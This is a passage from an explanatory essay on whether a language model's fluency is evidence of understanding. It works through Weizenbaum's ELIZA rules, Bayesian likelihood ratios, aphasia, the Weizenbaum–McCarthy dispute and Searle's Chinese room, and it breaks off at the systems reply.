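# Is a language model's fluency evidence that it understands? Weizenbaum's ELIZA argument and its limits

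## Background: fluent answers, understanding, and when one is evidence of the other

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give fluent answers, meaning that their prose is grammatical, coherent and suited to the conversation. Fluent prose can be true or false. Understanding means grasping what someone says well enough to draw correct conclusions from it and use it in new situations. People have asked whether fluency is evidence of understanding since at least 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a program called ELIZA. It held typed conversations by matching keywords and rearranging its user's words, but people still credited it with human qualities.

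Researchers have not settled whether language models understand language. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) takes the view that they do in its title and quotes the opposing view from Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who call the models "stochastic parrots" that handle the form of language without understanding it or intending to communicate. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) calls it hard to maintain that the leading models understand nothing, but allows that they may understand in a different way than we do. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether the models understand and, if so, in what sense.

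Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, observe that people who hear a sentence normally assume a rational, thinking person produced it. Among humans, that assumption is usually right. Saying that not all birds can fly shows some knowledge of birds, telling a fifteen-year-old that bars are off limits takes a little reasoning, and asking for a lift reveals a goal. The Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must tell the machine from a human, relies on the same assumption. When people apply it to machines, they infer "good at thought" from "good at language". Mahowald and colleagues class this inference as a fallacy and use ELIZA to show how little it takes to prompt it. People learned to judge speakers by dealing with other humans, and until recently nothing else produced fluent sentences.

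Even in humans, fluency and understanding usually go together, but not always. Aphasia, a language impairment that most often follows a stroke, can separate them in either direction. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect, according to research reviewed by Mahowald and colleagues. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech stays fluent but comprehension of spoken language suffers. *Speech and Language Therapists’ Views and Experiences* (Williams, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wernicke's aphasia accounts for 15% of aphasia cases just after a stroke and 5% a year later.

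In Wernicke's aphasia, mostly the rhythm and sentence structure of speech survive. *From thought to language* describes the speech as often empty of meaningful content, with wrong or invented words that the speaker may not notice. The fifteen therapists whom Williams and colleagues interviewed usually found the diagnosis obvious. The condition shows that smooth, grammatical speech can outlast comprehension. But language models produce coherent talk that keeps to the point, and Wernicke's aphasia offers no example of a person who does that for an hour while understanding none of it.

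### How a language model produces an answer

A programmer wrote ELIZA's rules by hand. Nobody writes the rules by which a language model answers; they emerge from training on text.

The model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, uses the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." One common method keeps "is", "beautiful", "in" and "summer" whole, makes the full stop a separate token, and splits the rarer "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". Splitting rare words keeps the vocabulary to a manageable size and lets the model process words that never appeared in its training text.

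Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it. Early language models estimated such factors by counting. A bigram model, for instance, uses only the previous word. It estimates how likely "cat" is after "the" by dividing the number of times "the cat" occurs in a body of text by the number of times "the" occurs. Counting fails for longer contexts because most long sequences of words never occur in the data.

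Current models replace the counts with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer using the tokens around it. "Bank" therefore gets a different representation in a sentence about withdrawing money than in one about a swimmer and a river. The attention mechanism determines how much each token affects another token's representation, and networks of this design are called transformers.

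The weights start out random. During pretraining, developers run text through the network, compare its prediction for each next token with the actual one, and adjust the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, weeks or months of computing, and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is simply the next token in the text. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use for answering questions.

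To make the language model useful, developers train it further on examples of instructions with suitable responses. They also ask people to judge its answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Where a program can check the result, as with a maths problem or a piece of code, they reward answers that pass the check instead of using human judges.

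These kinds of training bear differently on the question of understanding. Pretraining rewards output that resembles human writing, and most of the writers presumably understood what they wrote. Human ratings reward answers that people like. Neither rewards understanding separately, and the dispute is over whether a network could do so well at both without it. Checkable tasks are stricter, because a wrong answer gets no reward even if it is well written.

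Developers also train many models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect with an example adapted from real responses. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it meets a grinder, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without intermediate steps answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line, claiming, for example, that white sugar looks dark once it is in the coffee. A model with the steps considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. One riddle proves little about either type of model, but it shows that a wrong answer can come with a fluent and fairly ingenious explanation.

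Current models take images as well as text, and the software around a model can let it search the web, run code or operate a computer. ChatGPT, for example, is a system made up of several models, a chat interface, web access and some filters. This makes it harder to infer from a good answer what the model understands, because a fact in the answer may come from a web page the system has just fetched.

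### Three senses of "understanding"

One sense of understanding is knowing what words and sentences mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* calls this linguistic understanding and leaves it to philosophers of language. It focuses on other kinds, including understanding why something is so. A person can understand every word of "the house burned down because of faulty wiring" without knowing how wiring starts a fire. The encyclopedia's example of knowledge without much understanding is a student who memorises facts from a textbook, and such a student might recite them fluently. On most accounts, understanding why also requires getting the facts right, so someone who blames an arsonist for a fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why the house burned down, even if their explanation is coherent.

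A third sense is the conscious experience of comprehending, such as the feeling when a proof or a joke suddenly makes sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports that the philosopher Henk de Regt distinguishes this feeling from genuine understanding and argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Conspiracy theorists, for example, can have the feeling without the understanding. Whether a language model has any experiences is a separate question, and answering it would not show whether the model's conclusions follow from its premises. The question about fluent answers concerns the first two senses, understanding what someone says and understanding why things are so.

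Fluency and understanding both come in degrees. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives the example of a second-grader who believes that humans descended from apes. Strictly speaking, the belief is false, but the child has some grasp of evolution and is better off than someone who thinks humans did not evolve. A system could likewise understand a subject partly, or understand one subject and not another. If so, a single yes or no for all language models would be the wrong kind of answer.

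Robert Nozick, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, held that to understand something is to place it in a network of possibilities, including its connections to things that never happened. Someone who understands why the coffee spilled can tell what would have happened if nobody had knocked the table. People can repeat an explanation from memory, so a definition of understanding has to require drawing correct conclusions and dealing with new situations. Mahowald and colleagues make a related distinction between formal competence, which is getting the language right, and functional competence, which is using it in the world.

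### When fluency counts as evidence

An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) attributes this rule, the law of likelihood, to the philosopher Ian Hacking. The measure is the likelihood ratio, which for a fluent answer is

P(fluent | understands) ÷ P(fluent | does not understand)

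Fluency is evidence of understanding if a system that understands a question is more likely to answer it fluently than one that doesn't. The higher the ratio of the first probability to the second, the stronger the evidence. A system that understands the question and can write will nearly always answer fluently. Most of the disagreement is over how likely a system that doesn't understand the question is to answer fluently.

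Suppose a listener starts from even odds, a 50% chance that the system understands. After a fluent answer, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. If systems that understand answer fluently 99 times in 100, and systems that don't understand do so 90 times in 100, the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1. The odds become 1.1:1, and the probability of understanding rises only to 1.1 ÷ 2.1, or about 52%. If systems that don't understand answer fluently only about 5 times in 100, the ratio is about 20, and the probability rises to 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. The same answer, word for word, can be weak or strong evidence of understanding, depending on how likely a system without understanding was to produce it.

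The starting probability also matters. A sceptic who begins with a 10% probability that the model understands ends at 11% if the likelihood ratio is 1.1 and at 69% if it is 20. Two people with different starting probabilities can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether the model understands.

A clumsy answer can be more informative than a fluent one when nearly all answers are fluent, whether or not the system understands. With the first set of numbers, a system that understands gives 1 clumsy answer in 100, and a system that does not understand gives 10. The likelihood ratio for a clumsy answer is therefore 0.1, which lowers a listener's probability that the system understands from 50% to 9%.

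Longer conversations are harder to score. Ten fluent replies with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would multiply to about 2.6, enough to raise a listener's confidence that the speaker understands from 50% to 72%, but only if the replies were independent under both hypotheses. If one trick produces all ten, the tenth reply adds almost no evidence beyond the first. A longer conversation helps when it includes exchanges the trick can't handle.

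Hacking himself came to doubt that a given ratio represents the same amount of evidence in every application, a flaw that *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* proposes to fix by calibration. A more basic problem for language models is that nobody has measured the two probabilities, so the figures above are only illustrations. In practice, people estimate the second probability by asking what a system without understanding could do, and their estimates depend on which such systems they have in mind.

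ELIZA matters because it raised that second probability, the chance that a machine without understanding would answer fluently. It kept up a passable conversation with no grasp of its user's words, and Weizenbaum explained in print how it worked. Before 1966 it was reasonable to suppose that such a machine would soon produce nonsense. However, ELIZA did this in one kind of conversation, between a psychotherapist and a patient, where turning a remark back into a question is a good reply. Its success there gives no reason to expect that a keyword matcher could explain a lease to a tenant or find the mistake in a proof.

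The likelihood ratio therefore depends on the conversation. It may be close to 1 for a sympathetic question to an unhappy user, and much higher for a detailed reply that fits an unusual problem. Language models add a complication that didn't arise with ELIZA, because the trillions of tokens in their training data may already include that reply.

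## How ELIZA worked and what Weizenbaum concluded from it

*ELIZA*, which Weizenbaum published in January 1966, describes the program's method and includes a complete script, so a reader can work out by hand why the program gave nearly every reply in its best-known conversation. The user typed a remark on a typewriter connected to a large shared computer at MIT, pressed the carriage return twice and waited for the computer to type a reply. Users had to leave out question marks because the computer treated them as an instruction to delete the line.

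ELIZA read a script, a list of keywords with rules attached, and applied the rules to whatever the user typed. Its remarks about mothers or unhappiness came from the script, not from the program itself. Scripts existed in English, Welsh and German. The famous one, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the tradition of the psychologist Carl Rogers, who let patients lead and often repeated their own words back to them.

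### From keyword to reply

The program reads the remark from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by then held about 50. As it reads, the program swaps certain words: "I" becomes "you", "my" becomes "your", "you" becomes "I", and "am" becomes "are". It also reduces the remark to a single phrase or sentence. When it reaches a comma or full stop, it discards everything before that point if it hasn't found a keyword yet, and everything after it if it has.

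The script gives some keywords a rank. When a remark contains several keywords, ELIZA responds to the one with the highest rank, or to the earliest if they are tied. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me." If "I" determined the reply, the program might print "You say you know everybody laughed at you." He ranked "everybody" above "I" because people who complain about everybody usually have somebody in mind, so the reply becomes "Who in particular are you thinking of." In the published script, "computer" has a rank of 50, far above the ordinary keywords, so almost any sentence that mentions a computer gets a reply such as "Do computers worry you."

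Each keyword has decomposition rules, which are templates for splitting the remark into numbered parts. After the swaps, "It seems that you hate me" reads "It seems that I hate you." The template `(0 I 0 YOU)`, where 0 matches zero or more words, splits this into "it seems that", "I", "hate" and "you". The reassembly rule `(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)` then inserts part 3 into a stock phrase to produce the reply "What makes you think I hate you." If a template doesn't fit, the program tries the next one under the same keyword, and script writers put the catch-all template last.

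Most templates have several reassembly rules, which the program uses in turn before returning to the top of the list. The order can look like personality. A user who keeps typing "sorry" first gets a request not to apologise, then a remark that apologies aren't necessary, then a question about feelings, and the fourth time "I've told you that apologies are not required." That reply is just the fourth on the list, but it sounds like a therapist losing patience.

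ELIZA has two ways to answer a remark that contains no keyword. One, called NONE, is a list of stock phrases that suit almost anything, such as "Please go on." The other, called MEMORY, draws on earlier remarks. Whenever "my" is the winning keyword, the program builds a second reply from the same sentence and stores it. If a later remark has no keyword and an internal counter is in the right position, the program prints the oldest stored reply.

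### The published conversation, rule by rule

Partway through the conversation in the 1966 paper, the user types "It's true. I am unhappy." The first sentence contains no keyword, so the program discards it at the full stop. In the second, "I" and "am" are both keywords, and the swaps turn the sentence into "you are unhappy". Neither has a rank, so "I" wins by coming first. Its first template looks for "want" or "need" straight after "you" and fails. The second is

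`(0 YOU ARE 0 (*SAD UNHAPPY DEPRESSED SICK) 0)`

where the asterisk means that any one of the listed words will do. This template fits, and "unhappy" becomes part 5. It has four replies. The program had used the first of them one turn earlier, when the user's boyfriend came up as saying that the user was depressed much of the time, and it had printed "I am sorry to hear you are depressed." So it moves to the next and prints "Do you think coming here will help you not to be unhappy."

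The turns about the user's family follow from the rules just as directly. When the user mentions getting along with their mother, ELIZA replies "Tell me more about your family". When the user says the mother takes care of them, the reply is "Who else in your family takes care of you". "My father" gets "Your father", and a later remark that the father is afraid of everybody gets "What else comes to mind when you think of your father". The script lists these four replies in this order under a single template, and ELIZA fills the gaps with the user's words. The resulting sequence suggests a therapist moving from the family in general to the father.

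When the user types "Bullies" at the end of the conversation, the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that the user's boyfriend made them come here. The program had stored this question near the start, when the user complained about the boyfriend. "My" was the winning keyword in that complaint, so the program joined the sentence to the stock opening "Does that have anything to do with the fact that" and saved the result as a second reply. Under the published rules, four later sentences about the mother and father went into the store behind it. "Bullies" is not a keyword, so the program printed the first reply in the store. The question looks like the best moment in the exchange because it seems to connect bullying with the boyfriend, but the program would have printed exactly the same question if the user had typed "Thursday".

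The rules also let us predict how ELIZA would handle a sentence that isn't in the published conversation, such as "I am not unhappy." "Not" isn't a keyword, and the template for unhappiness accepts any words between "are" and the listed adjective, so this sentence would match it as "I am unhappy" would.

| Part | What the template accepts | "I am unhappy" | "I am not unhappy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any words, or none | none | none |
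| 2 | you | you | you |
| 3 | are | are | are |
| 4 | any words, or none | none | not |
| 5 | sad, unhappy, depressed or sick | unhappy | unhappy |
| 6 | any words, or none | none | none |

All the replies use part 5 and ignore part 4. A user who has just denied being unhappy gets the first reply on the list, "I am sorry to hear you are unhappy." The neighbouring template for good moods has the same fault, so "I am not happy" can produce "How have I helped you to be happy." If a user types "I am married to a sick man", ELIZA replies that it is sorry the user is sick.

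### Does explaining a program explain it away?

Weizenbaum opened the 1966 paper with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away." Once an observer sees how a program works, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away." The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum said he wanted readers to reassess ELIZA in just this way.

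Weizenbaum had been thinking about this for some years. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) reprints a passage from his 1962 article on a simple method for playing the board game gomoku. In it, he credited the AI researcher Marvin Minsky with the observation that people see intelligence in results they can't explain, and feel slightly fooled when they learn how it was done. Weizenbaum concluded sardonically that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people, and suggested measuring the programmer's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on.

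The maxim plausibly describes how people react, but it proves too much as an argument that the program lacks intelligence. Neuroscientists may one day explain, step by step, how a person hears that a friend isn't unhappy and decides not to offer sympathy. Nobody would conclude from this that the person had failed to understand the friend. If a full explanation always removed understanding, people would understand things only until science explained how they do it. Weizenbaum may not have meant the maxim so generally, since his observer is a faintly comic figure who will discuss curios only with people "less enlightened than he."

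A narrower argument still holds, and it depends on the details of this explanation. Weizenbaum imagined a foreigner who catches only the words "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days." To seem interested, the foreigner replies "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" He needs only a template that turns "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", and the template works "independently of the meaning of BLAH." ELIZA's published script would treat the nonsense word "slithy" the same way as "lonely", so "I am slithy" would produce "Is it because you are slithy that you came to me."

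ELIZA's rules don't always produce grammatical sentences either. When Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, ran an early version of the program from its original code and typed "your spoon is too big," it answered "What about your own spoon is too big."

ELIZA differs from a person in how the whole system behaves, even though a single nerve cell also fires without regard to what anyone is talking about. A person's reply normally changes when a speaker inserts "not", but ELIZA has no level at which the "not" in "I am not unhappy" makes a difference to the reply.

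Weizenbaum acknowledged that some meaning gets into the program. The rule that turns "everybody" into a question about somebody in particular relies on a shrewd guess about how people talk, and he called the whole script "in a loose way, a model of certain aspects of the world." But Weizenbaum made that guess himself when he wrote the rule, and the program applies it even where it doesn't fit, for example to a user who says that everybody needs oxygen.

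The narrow argument depends on access to the rules, because a reader couldn't tell from the conversation alone that "bullies" played no part in ELIZA's last reply. Language models have no such script to read, so researchers need another way to find out whether their answers depend on what the words mean.

### What the listener contributes

Weizenbaum attributed ELIZA's apparent insight to the person talking to it. He gave the example of a patient who says he went for a long boat ride and a psychiatrist who answers "Tell me about boats." The patient assumes the psychiatrist has some reason for asking, and doesn't conclude that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that "this assumption is one made by the speaker." The speaker then credits his partner with background knowledge and reasoning ability, which preserves his sense that someone is listening and understands.

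Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role because a psychiatrist is one of the few people who can pretend to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. A travel agent who answered the same way would lose the customer. The choice also meant that Weizenbaum didn't have to store facts about the world in the program.

Weizenbaum observed that people excuse a conversation partner's odd replies only up to a point. Their excuses grow more complicated until they become absurd, and people then decide that their partner isn't so clever after all. In a second paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (August 1967), he added that users were told to imagine a problem, pretend to be talking to a psychiatrist and never leave the role. When they did leave it, the replies got worse remarkably quickly.

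That paper also contains his best-known anecdote. His secretary had watched him work on the program over a long period and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after a few sentences she said to him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum took this as evidence of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding. But it is one incident, and he didn't report what she thought the program understood. People also want privacy when they write a diary, without supposing that the diary understands them. Still, the story suggests that someone can treat a conversation as personal even when they know their partner is a machine.

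The argument from ELIZA's rules is stronger than the anecdote. Weizenbaum wrote in 1967 that a reader who found the published conversation smooth had gone a long way towards confirming what he had said about the effort people put into conversations. Every machine response except the last depended only on the user's latest remark, so the reader supplied the continuity, including any sense that the therapist was closing in on the father.

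Weizenbaum published no measurements, however. He wrote in the 1966 paper that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human, but not how many or what they had been told. He proposed experiments, such as making the program systematically worse to find the point at which people stop believing in it. Shrager reports that MIT's archives hold Weizenbaum's outline for a paper on such studies, which he never finished. Researchers have since used ELIZA as a control in tests of newer systems, but in 1966 no one knew how much the listener contributed.

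Weizenbaum's argument also depends on ELIZA having no knowledge of its own. ELIZA returned the user's words with a few stock phrases, so any knowledge of families or boats had to come from the user or the scriptwriter. When a reply contains a correct fact the user didn't know, the user can't have supplied it.

Weizenbaum thought that people, too, talk without fully understanding each other. In an interview that Shrager quotes, he compared ELIZA's method to conversation at a cocktail party, where people give suitable answers to remarks they only half follow. "It's not cheating," he said. People can't stop to check every point, even in a serious discussion.

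### Drawing conclusions as the test

Since people can keep a conversation going in this way, Weizenbaum argued in the 1966 paper that doing so is a poor test of whether they have understood. The "crucial test of understanding, as every teacher should know," he wrote, is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they have been told.

Weizenbaum's example was a man who mentions that he isn't married and later speaks of his wife. A good listener would tentatively infer that the man is widowed or divorced, while keeping in mind that he might be confused. Under the published rules, ELIZA answers "I am not married" with "Is it because you are not married that you came to me." If the man then types "My wife hates boats", the script recognises "wife" as a family word and prints "Tell me more about your family." The program doesn't compare the two remarks. It has already discarded the first,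 and MEMORY will keep the second only as a sentence to print later.

Besides storing information, a program has to select what is worth keeping and work out what follows from it. Weizenbaum recognised that this was most of the difficulty. He wanted a future ELIZA to build a picture of the user's beliefs and detect contradictions among them. He expected that conversations with such a program "would often turn into arguments."

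Pointing out the problem with the wife would be much stronger evidence of understanding than asking another sympathetic question, because a keyword matcher would do it only by luck. The test still has to cover something new, since a program, like a pupil, may have memorised the answer.

Even in the 1960s, a program could pass the test in a small area. Weizenbaum's 1967 paper describes STUDENT, in which Daniel Bobrow, another MIT researcher, used a mechanism "not very different from an ELIZA script" to turn algebra problems written in English into equations, which a computer could then solve. STUDENT drew valid conclusions, but only about one kind of school exercise. If the test is right, pattern matching can be part of a system that understands something.

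This conflicts with the maxim about explaining away. Everyone could read how STUDENT worked, so by the maxim it was a curio, but by the teacher's test it had understood the problem. Weizenbaum didn't discuss the conflict in 1966, but the following year he firmly sided with the test.

### From hiding misunderstanding to admitting it

Weizenbaum also faulted ELIZA for hiding its failures. He described "the concealment of its lack of understanding" as one of the program's main objectives up to that point. In the DOCTOR script, the fourth reply to the keyword "yes" is "I understand." One of the NONE phrases, which the program prints when it finds no keyword, is "I am not sure I understand you fully". This is true, but it doesn't show what went wrong, and a user will probably take it as encouragement to say more.

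Hiding misunderstandings keeps people talking, but a user who doesn't know what the program has missed can't explain it. Weizenbaum therefore thought that a useful program would have to reveal what it had misunderstood. He also worried that people were beginning to base important decisions on computer output, when ELIZA showed how easily a machine could create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of judgment "deserving of credibility." "A certain danger lurks there," he wrote. In 1967 he acknowledged that everyone sometimes hides a misunderstanding, perhaps out of politeness, but thought that always doing so was a bad policy.

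By then he had written a new program, also called ELIZA, that could calculate, store results and use several scripts at once. In one demonstration he gave it formulas for the areas of a circle, a sphere and a square, told it that a ball had a radius of 10, and asked for the ball's area. The program asked whether it should assume that the ball was a circle, and he typed "no". It then asked whether the ball was a sphere and an object. He typed "yes", and it printed the area. Later he told it that a globe was a sphere and a sphere was an object, and it calculated the globe's area without asking any questions.

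ELIZA could also indicate that it had not recognized an input. Weizenbaum taught it some German phrases during the same session and then typed "is" where he had defined "ist". The program printed "I didn't understand you", and when he corrected the word it gave the right answer.

Keyword matching hadn't changed much, and only about a dozen keywords in this script led to templates. The new program was better because it had memory, could do arithmetic and regularly asked questions. Within a narrow area of geometry, it drew a valid conclusion from what Weizenbaum had told it and showed where its knowledge ended. Current language models cover far more subjects, but people can ask them to do both things too.

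### Understanding for a purpose

In his 1967 paper, Weizenbaum gave a more general account of what it would mean for a machine to understand. He argued that each person interprets words through a structure of beliefs built up over a whole life. To be certain that someone had understood you, you would have to see all their beliefs, which would amount to sharing their life. There can therefore be "no absolutely reliable test of understanding", for people or for machines.

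People nevertheless understand one another well enough to get by, and what counts as enough depends on what they are trying to do. A machine's understanding should meet the same standard. Weizenbaum wrote that it would be unfair to demand that a sentence call up the same images in the machine as in the speaker, since by that criterion "no human understands any other human." People who claim that a machine will never understand certain ideas can mean only that it won't understand them tolerably well, because the ideas belong to purposes that these people think unsuitable for machines.

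Weizenbaum wrote that people feel understood when their conversation partner asks relevant questions and eventually answers their question or solves their problem. He concluded that, by those criteria, the programs behind the conversations in his paper had "understood what they were being told."

One of those conversations came from a teaching script by Edwin Taylor of MIT's Education Research Center. The student has to explain how to set two clocks, one in New York and one in San Francisco, to read the same time. The student proposes sending two light signals from a point halfway between the cities. The program prints its interpretation of the plan for the student to confirm. It then prints a question about how the signals can leave "at the same time" when the meaning of that phrase is in question. The student answers that they leave from the same point, and the program accepts this.

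The exchange is impressive for 1967, but it is a single successful run through questions that Taylor had prepared. The paper doesn't show how the program handled a bad answer, or a good one that Taylor hadn't thought of. Its responses to such answers would be better evidence about understanding than another smooth lesson.

Weizenbaum's standard also has a weakness, because almost any program can meet it if the purpose is modest enough. If the purpose is to keep a patient talking, DOCTOR understands its patients quite well. The paper prints conversations with DOCTOR, and its conclusion doesn't exclude the program from counting as understanding. The standard is useful only if people fix the purpose before they look at the answers. They can then replace the general question about understanding with one they can test, such as whether the program understands enough about clocks to catch a student's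 mistake.

### *Computer Power and Human Reason* and John McCarthy's reply

Nine years later, Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) had a different emphasis. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary from the Social Science Research Council, highlights the book's distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a calculation that people can eventually program, while choosing requires judgment, which draws on emotions and other nonmathematical factors. According to the summary, the book concludes that artificial intelligence may be possible, but people should never let computers make important decisions because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom.

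John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) lists the review's charges and answers each one. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy traced the book to "new left" politics and to quarrels over appointments at MIT. McCarthy took the book to claim, among its main points, that computers can't be made to reason as powerfully as humans and that science isn't the main source of knowledge. He also saw no objection to computers giving psychotherapy if it cured people.

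Weizenbaum wrote in his book that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle attain, and that it would be wrong to call something impossible merely because nobody yet knew how to do it. His argument was about how a mind acquires its knowledge. He held that a computer's experience of the world must differ from a human upbringing, so its intelligence will always be alien to ours "with respect to a certain range of human affairs." On this view, machines cannot attain some kinds of human understanding, however well they reason.

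The claim needs more support than these passages give it. In his 1967 paper, Weizenbaum had pointed out that human lives differ too, and that a machine faced with unfamiliar purposes was no worse placed than he was, as a man, trying to understand "female jealousy." People understand each other well enough despite such differences. To show that machines can't, one has to explain why the difference between a machine and a person is of another kind. Weizenbaum also wrote in 1967 that all people share certain formative experiences, such as being born of a mother, which is the beginning of an answer. It remains open how much of what people know about grief, for example, depends on having had such a life, and how much a machine could learn from what people have said about it.

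The two men's dispute about therapy was over whether machines should treat patients, not whether fluent replies are evidence of understanding. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lost by it. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. That objection would apply even if the machine's therapy worked and it understood every word.

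The quarrel didn't produce much agreement. That September, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote to a colleague at Stanford that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had revised his review of the book, apparently in part because of Weizenbaum's comments, while McCarthy seemed disinclined to "modify (I would say 'correct')" his. Weizenbaum had ended his published response by remarking that it was no wonder they talked past one another.

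### What the recovered code changes

For about fifty years hardly anyone saw the original program. Lane and colleagues describe how copies took its place. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the firm BBN, wrote a version in the language Lisp soon after the 1966 paper, and it spread through the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977, just as home computers went on sale, a hobbyist magazine printed a short version in BASIC by Jeff Shrager. Most people who have tried "ELIZA" have used a descendant of one of these, nearly always one that plays the therapist.

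In 2021 Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original code among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane and colleagues typed in and repaired about 2,600 lines, wrote a few missing functions, and ran the result on an emulated IBM 7094 in December 2024. This version lacks some of the features in the 1966 paper, such as the ability to fall back on a second keyword, and it crashes when someone types a number. With the published script, it still reproduced the famous conversation almost exactly, though the team had to change "I'm" to "I am" in one line, and another line produced a fragment of script instead of a reply.

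Lane and colleagues also report that the archive holds many unpublished conversations, a lot of them edited by hand. Historians who use them as evidence of what ELIZA printed will have to allow for the editing. The rerun makes the best-known conversation safer to use, since anyone can now run the program and compare the output.

The code also fills gaps in the published description. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) found that the program treats "but" like a comma or full stop, a rule missing from the 1966 paper. This explains one reply that the published rules can't. The user says that the therapist is not very aggressive, "but I think" the therapist wants to hide it, and the program's reply is to ask what makes the user think the therapist is not very aggressive. Under the published rules alone, the question would have continued to the end of the user's sentence.

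Berry and colleagues count at least five major versions of ELIZA between 1965 and 1968 or later, and list scripts for teaching arithmetic, for psychiatric research at Massachusetts General Hospital, for discussing a poet's work and for parodying Richard Nixon. *Inventing ELIZA* (Ciston, Berry and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats ELIZA as a system for building conversations, of which the therapist was only one example. Shrager goes further, arguing that Weizenbaum meant it chiefly as a platform for research into how people interpret machines. The 1966 paper supports him, since its title calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication and its text proposes experiments. But Weizenbaum never carried out those experiments, and Shrager presents his account as a hypothesis.

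These abilities don't change DOCTOR, which still prints sympathy for people who have just said that they aren't unhappy. But "ELIZA" is a poor shorthand for a program that only matches keywords, since the 1967 version could calculate and ask for missing information. As of December 2025, Berry and colleagues had found no source code for the sophisticated later versions, which survive only in reports, user documents and printed conversations. Nobody can yet test the program that asked about the ball on questions its author didn't choose.

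## The view that fluent text shows no understanding because form is not meaning

Weizenbaum's case against DOCTOR rested on the particular rules it followed, and he expected better programs to understand more. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that no program can understand anything just by running, however good its answers are. He applied this argument to ELIZA, among other programs. People who deny that language models understand often rely on Searle, or on later arguments by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. On this view, a system can master the form of a language (its marks or sounds and their patterns) without learning what any of it means.

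### The Chinese room

Searle imagines himself alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, which he can't read. The rulebook tells him which characters to send back, going only by the shapes of the ones he receives. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The people outside conclude that someone in the room understands Chinese, but Searle still doesn't understand a word. He has done only what a computer does when it runs a program.

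Searle's immediate target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat it, and Schank's program could draw inferences of this kind. By the teacher's test that Weizenbaum described, the program had understood something, since the conclusion is valid and the story never states it. Searle denied that it had understood anything.

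In later writings he reduced the argument to a few steps:

1. A program operates on symbols only by their form.
2. Understanding requires mental states that are about something.
3. Operating on symbols by their form is not enough to produce such states.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle uses the room to support step 3. He also uses "understanding" in a special sense, to mean a mental state with content. If understanding only requires drawing correct conclusions and coping with new situations, the room understands Chinese, because Searle stipulates that its answers are as good as a native speaker's. That stipulation also makes the room and the native speaker equally likely to give any particular answer, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and no conversation can be evidence either way. Progress in language models therefore can't refute Searle, but his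 argument doesn't predict any mistakes they will make.

The best-known objection is the systems reply. Searle is only one part of the room, and the understanding might belong to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper, just as a person can understand Chinese although none of their nerve cells does. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

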